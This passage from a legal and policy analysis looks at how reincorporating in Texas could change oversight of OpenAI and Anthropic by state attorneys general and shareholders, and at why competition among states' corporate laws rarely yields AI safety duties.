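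Rob Bonta's best argument for 21 days' notice would rest on 19(c). He could say that Texas law gives directors more protection from lawsuits, which would make the Class N shares a weaker means of control. OpenAI would answer that the Foundation owns far more than the 3% a listed Texas company can require shareholders to hold before bringing a derivative suit, and that the Foundation could still dismiss directors without going to court. OpenAI would probably have the stronger argument if the Texas charter faithfully copied the current one.

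The wording creates a second problem for California, because paragraphs 19(b) and 19(c) refer to the company's "Delaware charter", which would no longer exist after a conversion. OpenAI could move to Texas, later change the mission in its new charter, and claim that the change needed no notice. A court would probably reject that claim, since paragraph 3 commits OpenAI Group to the same mission as the Foundation and neither side can end the memorandum alone. Still, a fifth item in paragraph 19 covering any change of state would have avoided the dispute.

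Delaware is better protected because its Department of Justice secured advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance" at OpenAI. A move to another state would probably qualify, since it would replace the company's entire body of corporate law. The condition, as announced, doesn't set a notice period or let Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings forbid a move. She could, however, tell California's attorney general, since their offices worked together on the original terms.

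### Why California would keep its authority

California already supervises the Foundation as an out-of-state charity, and the Foundation would still be one if it became a Texas nonprofit. In paragraph 6, it agreed that it operates and holds charitable assets in California.

Moving to Texas would make more difference to Delaware. If only OpenAI Group left, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, would still represent the beneficiaries of the OpenAI Foundation, a Delaware charity, and could sue its directors for misusing their control of the company. If the Foundation left too, she would lose most of that role, and Texas's attorney general would gain a similar one. The Foundation has no shareholders, so its board could make that decision.

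A move would also change the law that defines the Foundation directors' duties. Paragraph 5 would limit the effect, because it requires the directors to act with the loyalty and care that Delaware law demands and, as a contract term, would still bind the Foundation in Texas. A San Francisco court could then have to apply Delaware's standards to a Texas charity.

To leave the jurisdiction of California Attorney General Bonta, the Foundation would have to move its assets and operations, including its headquarters, out of the state. Moving the headquarters requires 21 days' notice, and Bonta could go to court to protect the charitable assets before they left.

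### Who could sue after a move to Texas

Texas has had its own PBC statute since 2017, modelled closely on Delaware's, so a developer could move there and keep its legal form. What would change is mostly how easily shareholders can sue:

| Who sues, and over what | In Delaware | After a move to Texas |
|---|---|---|
| A small shareholder, over a deal that benefits the founder | One share is enough | The company can require up to 3% |
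| A shareholder of a listed PBC, over neglect of the mission | $2 million of stock, or 2% if that is less | A similar rule, but the company could probably add its 3% threshold |
| The Foundation, over OpenAI Group's conduct | Yes | Yes |
| Delaware's attorney general, over the Foundation's conduct | Yes | Yes, unless the Foundation moves too |
| California's attorney general, over the Foundation's conduct | Yes | Yes |
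| Any state, over misleading statements to consumers | Yes | Yes |
| People injured by a product | Yes | Yes |

The second row matters most for Anthropic. If the company moved to Texas and adopted the 3% threshold, shareholders would need about $42 billion of stock at the offering price, instead of $2 million, to hold the directors to the mission. In practice, only the trust could then do so.

A move to Texas would change much less for OpenAI, because its most important supervisors don't rely on shareholders' rights. It could still affect the mission-only rule on safety. The rule would stay in the charter, but Texas judges would interpret it, and the state's business court has existed only since 2024.

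### Would competition ever produce safety duties?

Even a race to the top gives no reason to expect law that protects outsiders, because their losses don't appear in the share price.

Suppose a safety precaution would cost an AI developer an amount *c* and prevent expected harm *H* to the rest of the world, and that the company would itself bear a fraction *s* of the harm through lawsuits and lost customers. Shareholders gain from the precaution only if:

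*s* × *H* > *c*

If the precaution costs 2 and prevents harm of 20, society gains 18. But shareholders gain only if the company would have borne more than a tenth of the harm. If it would have borne only 5%, they lose 1, so a state that required the precaution would make its companies slightly less valuable. The well-informed investors in Winter's account would prefer another state, and the self-interested managers in Cary's would have no reason to disagree.

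Large disasters make the problem worse. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so a company worth $1.4 trillion can bear at most a tenth of the cost of a $14 trillion disaster, and a hundredth of the cost of a $140 trillion one. Investors therefore have the least reason to pay for precautions against the worst outcomes, which Anthropic's founders say they worry about most.

Defenders of competition have three replies. The first two, reputation and liability, both raise *s*. A bank that fears its AI supplier will lose control of its models can choose another supplier, and California can sue the supplier no matter where it is incorporated. These are good reasons to expect companies to take some precautions. But they apply equally to SpaceX in Texas and Anthropic in Delaware, so they give no state a reason to write safety duties into its corporate law.

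The third reply is that some investors care about outsiders. If enough of them would pay more for a company that is required to act safely, a state could attract such companies by making the commitment reliable. Chen and Mezzanotti's finding that PBCs attract investors with social goals gives this some support. Anthropic's offering is a larger test. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that PBC status could lead some investors to discount the stock. The mission did not keep investors away. In November they valued the company at about $1.4 trillion, up from $965 billion in May, and the underwriters bought all the extra shares their option allowed.

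It's less clear that investors paid for it, because they may have expected the directors to put the mission first only when that meant giving up little profit. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reported that the filing gives the company leeway on its promise, while Mowshowitz thought the filing played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A high share price could reflect investors who value the mission or investors who don't believe in it. Those who do value it can do little besides buy or sell shares. Anthropic warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

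In a study for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, Lévesque found that financial interests win under every legal form. She blames the cost of training and running AI systems. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all accept that AI is too important to leave to ordinary corporate incentives, she writes, but this expense forces AI companies to keep raising money.

Investors who can't outvote a company's founders can still refuse to buy its next issue of shares. This pressure is likely to be strongest when the company needs to raise more money. By October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, so it had hardly needed its investors' money. But it had promised to buy about $800 billion of computing power. The shares it sold in the offering brought in about $92 billion before fees, so it will have to earn or raise most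 of the rest.

Lévesque's argument is harder to apply to OpenAI, which accepted the mission-only duty on safety just when it badly needed investors. This suggests that a company's need for money can be used to strengthen its mission as well as to weaken it, if someone outside the company can hold up the transaction.

Other legal scholars put more weight on how a mission works in practice. Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley argued shortly before the offering that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery" (Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*). Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that these companies have to publish so little that outsiders can hardly judge how well they are governed. She thought OpenAI's final terms were better than the earlier plans, but worried that directors who sit on both boards would find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

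Delaware's permissive statute allowed Anthropic's founders to create their trust, and Nevada's allowed xAI to give up its mission. Founders who don't want a trust or a mission can get a charter without one in any of the fifty states, unless a charity controls their company.
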